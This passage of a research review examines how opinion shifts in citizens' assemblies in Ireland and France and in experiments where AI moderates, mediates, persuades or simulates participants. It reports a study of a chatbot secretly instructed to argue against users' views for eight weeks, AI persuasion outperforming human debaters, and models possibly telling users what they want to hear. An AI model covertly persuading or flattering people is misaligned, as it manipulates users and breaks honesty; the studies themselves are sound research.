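| 5 | 4.01 → 4.05 | 4.18 → 4.44 |

Support for change rose during every weekend on both questions. On the constitution in general, it fell back in three of the four gaps between weekends. In total, it rose 0.80 points during the weekends and fell 0.38 between them. This looks like a smaller version of the fading after America in One Room, except that members kept coming back and the gains outweighed the losses. The overall rise is some evidence that shifts in opinion can add up over repeated rounds. But the steps are small, and a slightly different group answered each time, partly because 24 new members joined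 along the way.

The share of members who wanted to change the position on abortion rose from 62 per cent at the start of the third weekend to 86 per cent at the end of the fifth. The number of undecided members fell from 25 to 4. Among the 74 people who answered both surveys, the change was statistically significant. Undecided members changed their views most, and members without a university degree changed more than graduates. Self-rated knowledge made no difference.

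There was no control group. Regression to the mean would draw undecided members towards the liberal average, but it can't explain why that average rose. News outside the assembly probably doesn't explain much either, since national polls hardly moved between early 2017 and the referendum. The members' discussions, the witnesses' testimony, and the fact that most members already leaned one way remain possible causes. Sunstein's law of group polarization predicts this kind of shift, and Farrell and colleagues say they lack the data to distinguish majority pressure from learning.

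The published figures also record views about the constitution. A member who went from undecided to wanting it changed may have come to think differently about the moral status of the foetus, or may only have decided that a constitutional ban was a bad way to deal with hard cases.

### The assembly and the referendum

In 2018, Irish voters repealed the amendment by 66 to 34 per cent, on a turnout of 64 per cent. Farrell and colleagues write that the assembly's conclusions were "definitively, the same as among the general public". The direction was the same, but the size of the majority was not. These figures leave out people who took no side, and the questions differed in wording:

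| | For change | Against |
|---|---|---|
| National survey, early 2017 | 62% | 38% |
| Assembly survey, start of third weekend | 87% | 13% |
| Assembly ballot, April 2017 | 87% | 13% |
| Assembly survey, end of fifth weekend | 94% | 6% |
| Average of 13 polls before the referendum | 65% | 35% |
| Referendum, 2018 | 66% | 34% |

Ordinary polls predicted the result almost exactly, while the assembly overstated support for change by about 20 points. The difference is easy to miss because 62 per cent of members wanted change at the start of the third weekend, the same as the national figure. But the members' figure includes undecided members in the total, while the national figure excludes undecided people.

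Even a perfect match between the assembly's result and the public vote would be weak evidence about informed opinion, because most voters had not spent five weekends on the subject. If an assembly shows what the public would think after doing so, the two results should match only if the campaign informed voters about as well as the assembly informed its members, or if more information makes little difference. A match can't show which of these is true, and in the second case the assembly would add nothing to what an ordinary vote already shows about the public's considered views.

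The referendum was not an independent test either, because the assembly's recommendations helped bring it about. If members had supported keeping the ban, there might have been no referendum to compare with their conclusions. People who knew a lot about the assembly were more likely to vote for repeal, but the assembly may have persuaded them, or people who already favoured repeal may have followed it more closely.

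Still, the referendum partly answers one criticism of the assembly. In 2017, an adviser to the anti-abortion group SPUC said that the assembly's result "in no way reflects the view of the Irish people", according to SPUC's *Citizens' Assembly recommends unrestricted abortion in Ireland*. The referendum showed that this was wrong about the constitutional ban, but it is weaker evidence about unrestricted access, because voters decided whether to remove the ban, not which grounds or time limits the law should allow.

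### The end of life in France

The French prime minister asked a citizens' convention whether the rules on end-of-life care suited people's different situations or needed changing. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory body, ran it over 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023. Callers rang random phone numbers and selected people by sex, age, region, type of area, education and occupation. This still brought in few very poor people, so the anti-poverty charity ATD Quart Monde recruited six more, the organisers told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The convention had 185 members, one of whom later resigned.

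Members learned about the subject, deliberated, and then drafted a report. According to the CESE, they heard from more than 60 people, including six representatives of religions. The main dispute was over assisted dying, which covers assisted suicide, where patients take the lethal drug themselves, and euthanasia, where someone else gives it to them.

Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne favorable à une aide active à mourir* reported that in February 2023, after nearly three months of debate, France's citizens' convention voted to allow assisted dying, with 75 per cent in favour and 19 per cent against. Of the 184 members, 167 were present. In April, 75.6 per cent were in favour and 23.2 per cent against, according to *Draft law on assisted dying after citizens' assembly*. Parliament then took up the question, and the resulting bills were on the Senate's agenda in May 2026.

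These votes can't show how opinion moved before February. The official evaluation can't reliably show this either, because the evaluators began work only in March 2023 and had to rely on members' memories. Hoibian, Albérola and Taboury report in *Un débat respectueux, nuancé et productif entre citoyens est possible* that more than half of the 123 members who answered their survey said they had changed their minds. About a quarter said they had reached a stable view in the learning phase, nearly half while deliberating, and 22 per cent during the drafting. But such recollections proved unreliable in the Finnish minipublics. Support for assisted dying barely moved between the two votes, so if the memories are accurate, changes during the drafting must have largely cancelled out or concerned details.

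Hoibian and colleagues also compare the convention with ordinary polls. Support for the principle of assisted dying was similar in both. More than eight in ten French people supported medically assisted suicide for very old people with an incurable illness, and 76 per cent of members supported assisted dying for adults with an incurable physical illness or physical suffering that treatment can't relieve. But 56 per cent of the public would have allowed assisted suicide for any adult who freely chose it, whatever their health, while only 22 per cent of members favoured access without conditions. Members may have become more cautious after meeting carers and families, or more cautious people may have joined. Hoibian and colleagues leave the question open, and differences in wording may account for part of the gap.

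If deliberation caused the difference, it made French members more restrictive than the public on this point, whereas Irish members became more liberal during their assembly. Two cases are weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that deliberating on a moral question always moves people in the same direction.

### What happened to the minorities

After the Irish assembly's vote, Laffoy told members whose opinions "did not emerge in the final vote" that the report would take those opinions into account (The University Times, *Citizens' Assembly overwhelming endorses dramatic increase in abortion access*, 2017). The published report gives the result of every ballot and prints members' written comments word for word. Pro-life members also seem to have found it easier to take part over time. *Perceived discourse quality in the Irish Citizens' Assembly deliberations on abortion* (Farrell,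 Suiter and colleagues, 2022) found that satisfaction with access to the conversation rose particularly among them.

The number of Irish members who wanted to keep the constitutional position was too small and erratic to show whether dissent faded. It was eight at the start of the third weekend, three at the end of the fourth, ten on the Saturday of the fifth and five on the Sunday. A large minority still disagreed about how far to go, with 29 members voting against access without restriction as to reasons.

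In France, some members who opposed assisted dying complained that nobody was listening to them. The organisers responded by letting like-minded members meet in "opinion groups" to develop their arguments. This carried a risk of group polarization, but nobody appears to have tested whether the groups made their members more extreme. In the evaluation survey, 57 per cent said the groups had helped discussion, and 27 per cent said they had limited the clash of views. The Collège des garants (2023), four outside experts who monitored the convention, thought that voting early and making the groups visible had encouraged people to produce arguments.

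Opponents also received about half of the space in the final report, although they were only a quarter of the members, and one of them thanked the others for it. Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, cites an argument by Dryzek and Niemeyer that supports this choice. They argue that every standpoint from which people might criticise a policy should have a voice, but need not get space in proportion to its supporters. Readers of such a report can therefore learn members' reasons from the text, but they need the votes to learn how many members held each view.

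In the last two months, the share voting against assisted dying rose from 19 to 23 per cent as abstentions fell, though different people may have been present. At the end, 92 per cent voted to adopt the report. If the same people took part in both votes, well over half of the opponents must have endorsed a report whose main recommendation they rejected. The final vote showed agreement that the report was a fair account of the debate, not a consensus on assisted dying. A former member, Jean-Noël Jourdan, later told the Assemblée nationale that 184 citizens could not possibly agree on a single position.

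### Who agrees to take part

When researchers first asked Irish members about abortion, 9 per cent wanted to keep the constitutional position, while 23 per cent of the public said they would vote against repeal. Some conservatives may already have changed their minds during the first two weekends. But on the general question about the constitution, which researchers asked from the first morning, 5 per cent of members opposed change, compared with 22 per cent of the public.

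Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives stayed away. Recruiters told people that abortion was on the agenda just as media coverage of the campaign for repeal was growing, and people who feel outnumbered often prefer to keep quiet. The rule against campaigners may have put others off.

Suppose opponents had made up 23 per cent of members instead of 9, all of them had voted for the most restrictive option, and the other members had split as they actually did. Calculated roughly, the majority against keeping the article in full would have fallen from 87 to about 74 per cent, and the majority for access without restriction as to reasons from 64 to about 54. The main decisions would still have passed, but by margins closer to the referendum's.

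Apouey, Pénigaud and Santoro found in *Citizens' Convention on End-of-Life (France, 2022–2023)* that the convention was not really representative, because it had too many graduates, managers and residents of large urban areas. Matching members to the population on such characteristics wouldn't remove every difference. Hoibian and colleagues reported that 48 per cent of members of France's earlier climate convention said they trusted other people, compared with 18 per cent of the population. People who trust strangers may also be more easily persuaded by them in an assembly.

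A Polish study shows how self-selection can hide the effect of deliberation on people who might respond differently. *Deliberative mini-publics as learning schools for democracy?* (Paulis and Pospieszna, 2024) examined Poland's first national assembly, which addressed energy poverty and followed eight years of right-wing populist government. Members came to feel better informed, more interested in politics and more able to influence it, and they became more supportive of minipublics. The study found no significant difference in these changes between members who were dissatisfied with democracy or held radical views and the other members.

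Paulis and Pospieszna see this as a sign that everyone benefits, but they also call the findings inconclusive, because assemblies tend to recruit people already engaged in politics. Radicals who volunteer for several weekends of discussion are probably not typical of radicals. The study could also have missed a real difference, especially in a group as small as an assembly. And the outcomes were mostly attitudes to politics, so the study provides little evidence about whether radical members changed what they valued.

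Recruiters can correct for some of this by choosing members partly by their opinions. Britain's Climate Assembly did so with attitudes to climate change, and Farrell and colleagues recommend this approach. They also argue that conservative witnesses and advocacy groups presented the missing arguments to the Irish members. But witnesses don't fully replace missing members, because they leave after their session and can't answer points that come up later in the table discussions.

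### Organisers and experts

Laffoy chose the Irish speakers with the help of expert advisers and, except in the session on ethics, sought people who would give facts without taking a side. In France, a committee of fourteen ran the convention. It included six CESE councillors, two members of the national ethics committee, a philosopher and two ordinary citizens who had served in the climate convention. In a parliamentary question, *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie*, Gruet (2023) questioned the convention's independence and neutrality. The European Conservative's *France* complained that a Belgian expert had told members everything was going well in Belgium, where euthanasia is legal.

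The Collège des garants replies that the organisers had published so much material that some of the hostility could only come from people who hadn't read it. Publishing this material lets outsiders check for bias, but it can't show what members would have concluded after hearing different experts. Lindell notes that researchers have done surprisingly little work on how experts affect citizens, and passes on the suggestion that members talk in small groups before and after each hearing, so that they neither defer blindly to an expert nor pick out only what suits them.

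The experts who monitored the French convention were more worried about the people who wrote the questions, and wanted its governing committee, not the facilitators, to have the final say over the wording of votes. Some votes were also nearly impossible to interpret. Members who opposed assisted dying could vote on who should have access to it, and could sometimes also abstain, register their opposition or not vote at all. An opponent who voted for strict conditions might have been accepting the new law and trying to improve it, or trying to keep it as narrow as possible.

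Facilitation also affected who had influence. Of the French members surveyed, 53 per cent thought the facilitators had done a lot to help less confident people speak, but 40 per cent thought they had only partly succeeded. One member complained that "leaders" dominated the working groups. The drafting stage favoured people who write easily.

### What a longer process adds

A weekend poll produces a number for each proposal, while an assembly can also produce a text that explains the numbers. The French report sets out 19 models of access to assisted dying and eight groups of opinion, with each group's arguments and proposed safeguards. A summary of research in Logiques de l'Agir (2024) describes the report as a hybrid of collective decisions and an overview of opinions, and says the organisers felt pulled between the two. Because the report offered so many options, the monitors found it hard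 to tell what the majority wanted, and feared that the convention had partly avoided deciding.

More time also seems to help members understand a subject. *Measuring Epistemic Deliberation on Polarized Issues* (Suiter, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) compared the Irish assembly's debates with those of a parliamentary committee that discussed abortion soon afterwards, and found that the citizens showed a more complex understanding. But the politicians also had parties and voters to think about, so time may not be the only reason for the difference.

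A joint text can't show what each member believes in private. Members may accept a sentence because they believe it, because they are tired, or because the others gave way on something else. The French convention labelled a proposal "collective" only if more than 66 per cent voted for it, so the collective part of its report leaves out proposals on which members split evenly. Experiments on groups that have to decide together suggest that some agreement disappears once people choose alone again. Testing for this in an assembly would require private surveys before the first session, after the last one and some months later. Organisers could also recruit twice as many willing people as they need and choose at random who attends, using the rest as a control group.

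Even then, it would be unclear how much of the change came from moral reflection. The French monitors regretted that members had not heard more debate between specialists, such as moral philosophers, which might have taken the ethical reasoning further. But they also asked why citizens chosen by lot should have to reason more deeply about ethics than the politicians and voters who normally decide.

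## Experiments in which AI moderates, mediates or replaces the discussion

The Irish and French assemblies relied on facilitators, expert advisers and the people who drafted the questions, and critics could suspect any of them of steering the members. Researchers have begun to use software for these jobs, and in some experiments an AI model also replaces the other participants. When software only runs the meeting, the results are close to those of an ordinary deliberative poll. They differ more as AI contributes more of the discussion.

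### Automated moderators

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes Stanford's online platform, where groups of about 8 to 15 people deliberate by video without a human moderator. Participants queue to speak, and the software limits the length of each turn. When the group reaches a proposal, the software displays arguments for and against it. It privately prompts people who have said little, and may suggest an argument that the group has hardly discussed. It also flags abusive language, and human supervisors can step in. The software doesn't summarise the discussion, correct false statements or take a side, and groups vote only on procedure. More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025, including those in the two Meta polls in which Goyal and colleagues measured opinion mixing.

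AI has a small part in this, since organisers still choose and vet the arguments on the screen. A trial in Finland tested whether people's views change differently without a human moderator. It randomly assigned people to meet in person or by ordinary video call, both with a human moderator, or to use the platform. Their opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions. A trial in Nepal, where participants could hear but not see each other, mostly confirmed this.

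Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, report these trials without giving figures. "Similar" results could still differ by enough to matter. About 270 people used the platform in each country. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a comparison between two groups of 250 people would miss a real difference of 0.4 points more than half the time. That difference would be nearly half the average net change in the 21 pooled polls, which was about 0.9 points on such a scale.

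AI can also improve a conversation without changing anyone's opinion. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested messages, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and defend their views, but neither side's policy positions changed. AI could therefore make a long reflection more respectful without changing the views people end up with.

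AI moderation may also change who takes part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which 1,850 people in Germany read descriptions of tasks such as fact-checking and summarising arguments, each randomly attributed to a human or an AI system. People were less interested in taking part when AI did the work, and expected the discussion to be worse. The effect depended on their existing views of AI, so an AI-run minipublic might attract too many people who like the technology, which would matter most if the subject were AI itself. But the respondents were reacting to descriptions, and some might change their minds after trying it.

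### Thinking with an AI before the discussion

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which AI helped people prepare for a discussion with each other. The 1,173 participants read a neutral introduction to one of three American policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by the police. For the next seven minutes, some chatted with an AI model that asked what they thought, knew and assumed, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered the same kinds of question alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three, usually with at least one supporter and one opponent.

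Participants rated the policy on a seven-point scale at the start, after the seven minutes, and at the end:

| | AI chat | Writing alone | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating during the seven minutes | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average individual shift during the seven minutes | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average individual shift over the whole session | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Change in the distance between a group's furthest-apart members during discussion | −0.56 | −0.45 | −0.37 |

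People's views moved in the same direction however they had prepared for the discussion. On average, they moved against facial recognition (by 0.34 points) and the Medicaid requirements (by 0.33), and hardly moved on public broadcasting. The total amount of individual change was also about the same. The main effect of the AI chat was that more of the change happened during preparation and less during the discussion.

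Views converged most in the groups that had prepared with AI, but Li and colleagues don't report testing whether the difference from the other groups was significant. A rough calculation suggests it wasn't. The p-value for the video groups implies a standard error of about 0.14. If the figure for the AI groups is about as uncertain, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between −0.56 and −0.37 about a third of the time. It is safer to say that discussion made views converge in all three conditions.

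The experiment also bears on the disagreement about whether people change their minds in private thought or in discussion. People who watched an unrelated video still moved by an average of 0.24 points during the seven minutes, so most of the movement at that stage must be noise. The AI chat added about 0.18 points. Discussion then moved the AI groups by 0.55 points and the video groups by 0.70. Group discussion therefore seems to have moved people more than a short period of guided thought did. However, some of the movement during discussion must be noise too, and seven minutes is much less time than a juror has to think.

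The AI chat improved the discussions. When a separate copy of the same AI model rated the messages for how well people justified their claims, respected counterarguments and looked for common ground, about 62 per cent of the AI groups scored above the typical video group. The 88 groups whose members all started on the same side showed no such benefit. If better arguments led people to different conclusions, the groups with better discussions should have ended up with different views from the other groups, but on average they did not.

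Writing alone made people's views slightly more extreme than watching the video did. This was one of many exploratory comparisons and only just reached statistical significance, but it fits the concern that people who reflect alone mainly rehearse reasons for what they already think. Reflecting with the AI model didn't have this effect, perhaps because it kept asking about the other side. Li and colleagues instructed it to stay neutral and ask questions, and they warn that the results may not apply to ordinary chatbots, which people use to get answers.

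### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave AI a larger role with a system it named after Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, groups used it to look for statements their members could all endorse. The members write to the system and not to each other. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure takes about 15 minutes:

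1. Each member writes a short opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model uses each member's written opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each draft, which gives a predicted ranking for every member.
4. The system combines these rankings as if counting a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the winner or a few of the leading drafts. If there are several, members rank them and the best-ranked one becomes the group's statement.
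5. Members write critiques of the statement. The system uses these, together with the original opinions and the first statement, to draft and rank revised versions in the same way.
6. Members choose between the original and the revised statement.

The researchers trained both models on earlier participants' rankings and ratings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed most to how much people liked the results. An ordinary chatbot that wrote only one statement would lack this step.

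The 2024 study had 5,734 participants, who found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a little over 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's version. That is a modest advantage, since 50 per cent would be a tie. The AI also took seconds, while a human mediator needed several minutes.

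Group members were less divided afterwards than before, which matters more for predicting how views change. People who only shared their opinions with each other did not converge, so the statements and critiques seem to have caused the convergence. In a sample chosen to match the UK population, different groups also moved in the same direction on some topics.

This convergence is harder to interpret than convergence in a deliberative poll, because the system searches for wording that as many members as possible will accept. Members might change their minds because they read a good statement and see the force of the other side's reasons. But they might also move towards a statement just because it seems to be what the group thinks. If so, the convergence could disappear once people decided alone again, as the moderation did in the laboratory experiment on social dilemmas.

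### What counts as common ground

The way the system counts predicted preferences also affects which statement wins. Suppose that three members of a group support a policy and two oppose it, and that the system has drafted three statements. The table shows how much each member would agree with them, from 0 to 10:

| Statement | Each of three supporters | Each of two opponents | Average | Least satisfied member |
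|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the policy | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Adopt it with exemptions | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Reject it | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 2 |

In a ranked election, the first statement beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the group's "common ground" is the majority's own position. The statement with exemptions would win if the system compared average ratings or tried to satisfy the least satisfied member. DeepMind researchers tried rules like these in an earlier version. Tessler and colleagues doubt that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and object that people could gain influence by exaggerating. They add that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. Under any of these rules, somebody has to decide how much a minority's objections should count.

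The system's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the statements revised after critiques gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers alone would. Ordinary AI summaries seem to do worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which used contributions from 7,500 Americans, found that such summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Inviting critiques may explain the difference, because people can object when a statement leaves them out.

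Some critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, in which people reach their own conclusions together. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that organisers should steer a discussion towards consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, complains that the design gives humans a secondary role. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), Habermas told a German newspaper that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and seemed to be using his name for publicity.

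The groups still converged, but these objections make the convergence less informative about reflection. People might otherwise have discovered a new question, or decided that they disagreed more deeply than they had thought, and a process that rewards agreement would tend to hide that. People who have to answer each other might also change in ways that people who only edit a shared text do not.

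### Talking to an AI in place of other people

The most direct comparison between AI and a deliberative poll is *DeliberationBench* (2026), by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx. It uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, covering taxes and benefits, voting reform, energy, and how AI chatbots should behave. Three of the four were America in One Room polls, and the fourth was organised with Meta. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person to one of twelve topics and one of six AI models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1.

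Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, while the rest, the control group, chatted with it about travel. The researchers encouraged participants to treat the model as a discussion partner and did not instruct the model to argue for anything. A typical discussion lasted ten minutes. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after their conversations, and individual answers shifted by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room questions and 1.30 on the Meta questions.

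Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in support for each proposal with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support, or to lose less, after the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant on both sets of questions, with a p-value of 0.01 for the Meta poll and 0.02 for the America in One Room polls. In the control group it was not significant on either set (0.26 and 0.46 respectively).

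The researchers conclude that discussing the topic caused the similarity. They are probably right, but the control group is weaker evidence than it looks. It had only about 85 people per topic, compared with roughly 255 who discussed the topic, so its averages were much noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. Testing directly whether the two associations differ would give better evidence than two separate p-values. An association also shows only that the proposals came in a somewhat similar order, not that the AI conversations moved opinion as far as the polls had.

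The spread of views changed in the opposite direction:

| Change, on a scale from 0 to 10 | AI conversations | Original polls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, America in One Room questions | +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Standard deviation, Meta questions | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | +0.03 | −0.31 |

The fall of 0.13 in the polls is almost the same as the average homogenization within groups that Luskin and colleagues found in their 21 polls, which was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the AI conversations, people's views differed slightly more than before. This increase was statistically significant compared with their own earlier answers (p < 0.01), but not compared with the control group (p = 0.07). The conversations fairly clearly didn't bring people together as the polls had, but it is less clear that they pushed people apart. The partisan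 gap didn't shrink either. It rose by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.71), and the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy), whereas people with opposing views would have challenged them. They did not test this explanation, and another of their results suggests that it is incomplete. If the models had mainly flattered people, supporters and opponents of a proposal should have moved in opposite directions. But the association with the polls remained when the researchers looked separately at people with different initial attitudes and at supporters of different parties.

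Opinions may have spread out for other reasons. Each person steered their own conversation, so a Democrat worried about pollution and a Republican worried about fuel prices may have learned different facts about the same proposal. In a deliberative poll, they would have heard each other's concerns. The spread may also have grown because people had hardly thought about some of the proposals. About half of the proposals concerned chatbots, for example whether they should be predictable or edgy. If so, the wider spread isn't necessarily a bad sign, because good deliberation can also spread opinions out.

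To find out, researchers could give some people a model that always presents the strongest case against their view, and others a model that presents the same points to everyone. If only the first model narrowed the spread, too little challenge would be the likely cause. If both did, differences in what people learned would explain more.

The choice of topics also limits the comparison. Hewitt and colleagues left out questions on which the facts had changed since the polls, including immigration, where the Dallas participants had moved furthest. The six models had very similar effects, which is some evidence that the results don't depend on one company's design. But the models may also have been trained on the same texts, possibly including the briefing materials or published results of these polls. The association might then partly reflect material about deliberative polls in the training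 data.

### AI that tries to persuade

The models in *DeliberationBench* had no side to argue for. When researchers give them one, the effects are larger and the researchers choose the direction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policies. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. These are the effects compared with a chat about something non-political:

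| Persuader | Effect on agreement | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. Nearly half of people who initially opposed the assigned position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a charity.

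Most of AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This matters for reflection because a longer list of reasons isn't necessarily a fairer one. An AI system can give someone the one-sided arguments that Sunstein blames for group polarization, even without a like-minded group.

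Models with similar effects in open discussion can differ in how well they persuade when told to. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

However, hardly anyone talks to a chatbot to hear it argue against them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants got a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.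 The others used the normal version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects would be 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The covert version had few opportunities to influence people. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage them, 40 per cent of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If only people who had such a conversation could be influenced, the effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of that of the open conversation.

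The weekly surveys showed no sign that covert persuasion built up over time. This is some evidence that many small influences need not add up to a large change, but the arguments were rare and brief, and an AI-run reflection would give people far more of them. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented a favourable view of it. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Views that people reach with AI can therefore last for weeks, though this follow-up was much shorter than the ten months after which most of the shifts in America in One Room had faded.

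The open conversations also show how easily a designer can use AI to make views converge. Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against each person's existing view. This moved supporters of basic income 0.42 standard deviations towards opposition and opponents 0.22 towards support, so the two camps ended up about 0.64 standard deviations closer together than they would otherwise have been. The same chatbot could presumably have pushed them apart by arguing for what each person already believed. Convergence in an AI-run process therefore doesn't establish that people have found the better-supported view, since the designer may have set up the AI to produce it.

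### AI models that deliberate in people's place

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the remaining bottleneck and describes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. With enough computing power, such representatives could go through years of discussion in a day. Their conclusions would be informative about the people they represent only if the representatives changed their minds as those people would, and for the same reasons.

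*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) checked this against a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built 498 simulated participants, giving each one the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. They did this with six AI models. The simulated participants answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments, discussed the issue in groups of six for three rounds, and answered again. In another version, they wrote three rounds of arguments without seeing anyone else's.

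The table shows the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who took a side:

| Stage | Real panel | Range across six AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |
| After writing without discussion | Not tested | 27.9% to 48.6% |

Every model ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the panel recommended. Reading the arguments made the real panel slightly more favourable to the reactors, but made the simulated participants less favourable in five of the six models. The real discussion hardly changed the panel's overall position, while the simulated one moved some models by 18 percentage points. The comparison isn't perfect, because the panel met for three days with experts and moderators. But the discussion can't explain why five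 of the six models differed significantly from the panel before anyone had read or said anything.

The simulated participants also ended with similar views whether they had discussed the issue or only written arguments by themselves. When the researchers showed them an argument against their position and labelled it as one they had written earlier, between 81 and 93 per cent switched sides. In every model, fewer switched when the argument was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label. In *Shaping Our Future*, by contrast, even people who said nothing moved towards the views they heard most in their group.

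A small change in the instructions could largely stop the simulated participants from changing their minds. In related tests on other issues, about half of them switched sides over three rounds when the researchers did not restate their starting position, but far fewer did when a single line reminded them of it. Reminding the simulated Shin-Kori panel of the real respondents' first answers also brought its final results closer to the real ones, but mainly because the simulated participants stuck to those first answers. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore set how open-minded the simulated public is without any evidence of how open-minded the real public is.

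A reader could not detect these problems from the transcripts. The simulated participants answered each other politely, justified their claims and gave reasons for both sides. Discussions in which nobody changed their mind scored about as well on most measures of quality as those in which many did. Li and colleagues used a similar measure to judge real discussions, so a high score should not count as evidence that people influenced each other.

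Minority views largely disappeared in other tests by Jang and colleagues, who gave 640 simulated Koreans detailed life stories and asked them eight questions from national surveys. On a question about balancing work and family, 61 per cent of real respondents preferred flexible working to higher parental leave payments, while virtually all of the simulated ones did. In answers to the original questionnaires, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave identical pairs of answers 46 or 47 per cent of the time, compared with at most 8 per cent for two real people.

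Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, found different errors when they simulated the participants in America in One Room. They gave five models the real participants' characteristics, showed them balanced briefing materials, and compared their answers before and after. Their main test had no discussion. One set of questions asked about the other party's supporters, for example whether they "don't know enough". Real participants became slightly less hostile over the weekend, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulated participants changed as follows:

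| Model | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

Depending on the model, a government that relied on this simulation might conclude that balanced information makes people hate each other, has no effect, or works several times better than it does. All the models also gave less varied answers than the real participants. The researchers think the models rely on stereotypes of how a Democrat or a Republican would react. Letting the simulated participants talk to each other brought GPT-5.1 closer to the human result but made Gemini overshoot even more, to 18 times the human change.

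Part of the apparent change had nothing to do with politics. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the drop among real people who spent a weekend together. The models did not see their earlier answers, so putting a long text before the question may have been enough to change the reply. A test of simulated deliberation therefore needs an irrelevant text for comparison, just as a deliberative poll needs a control group.

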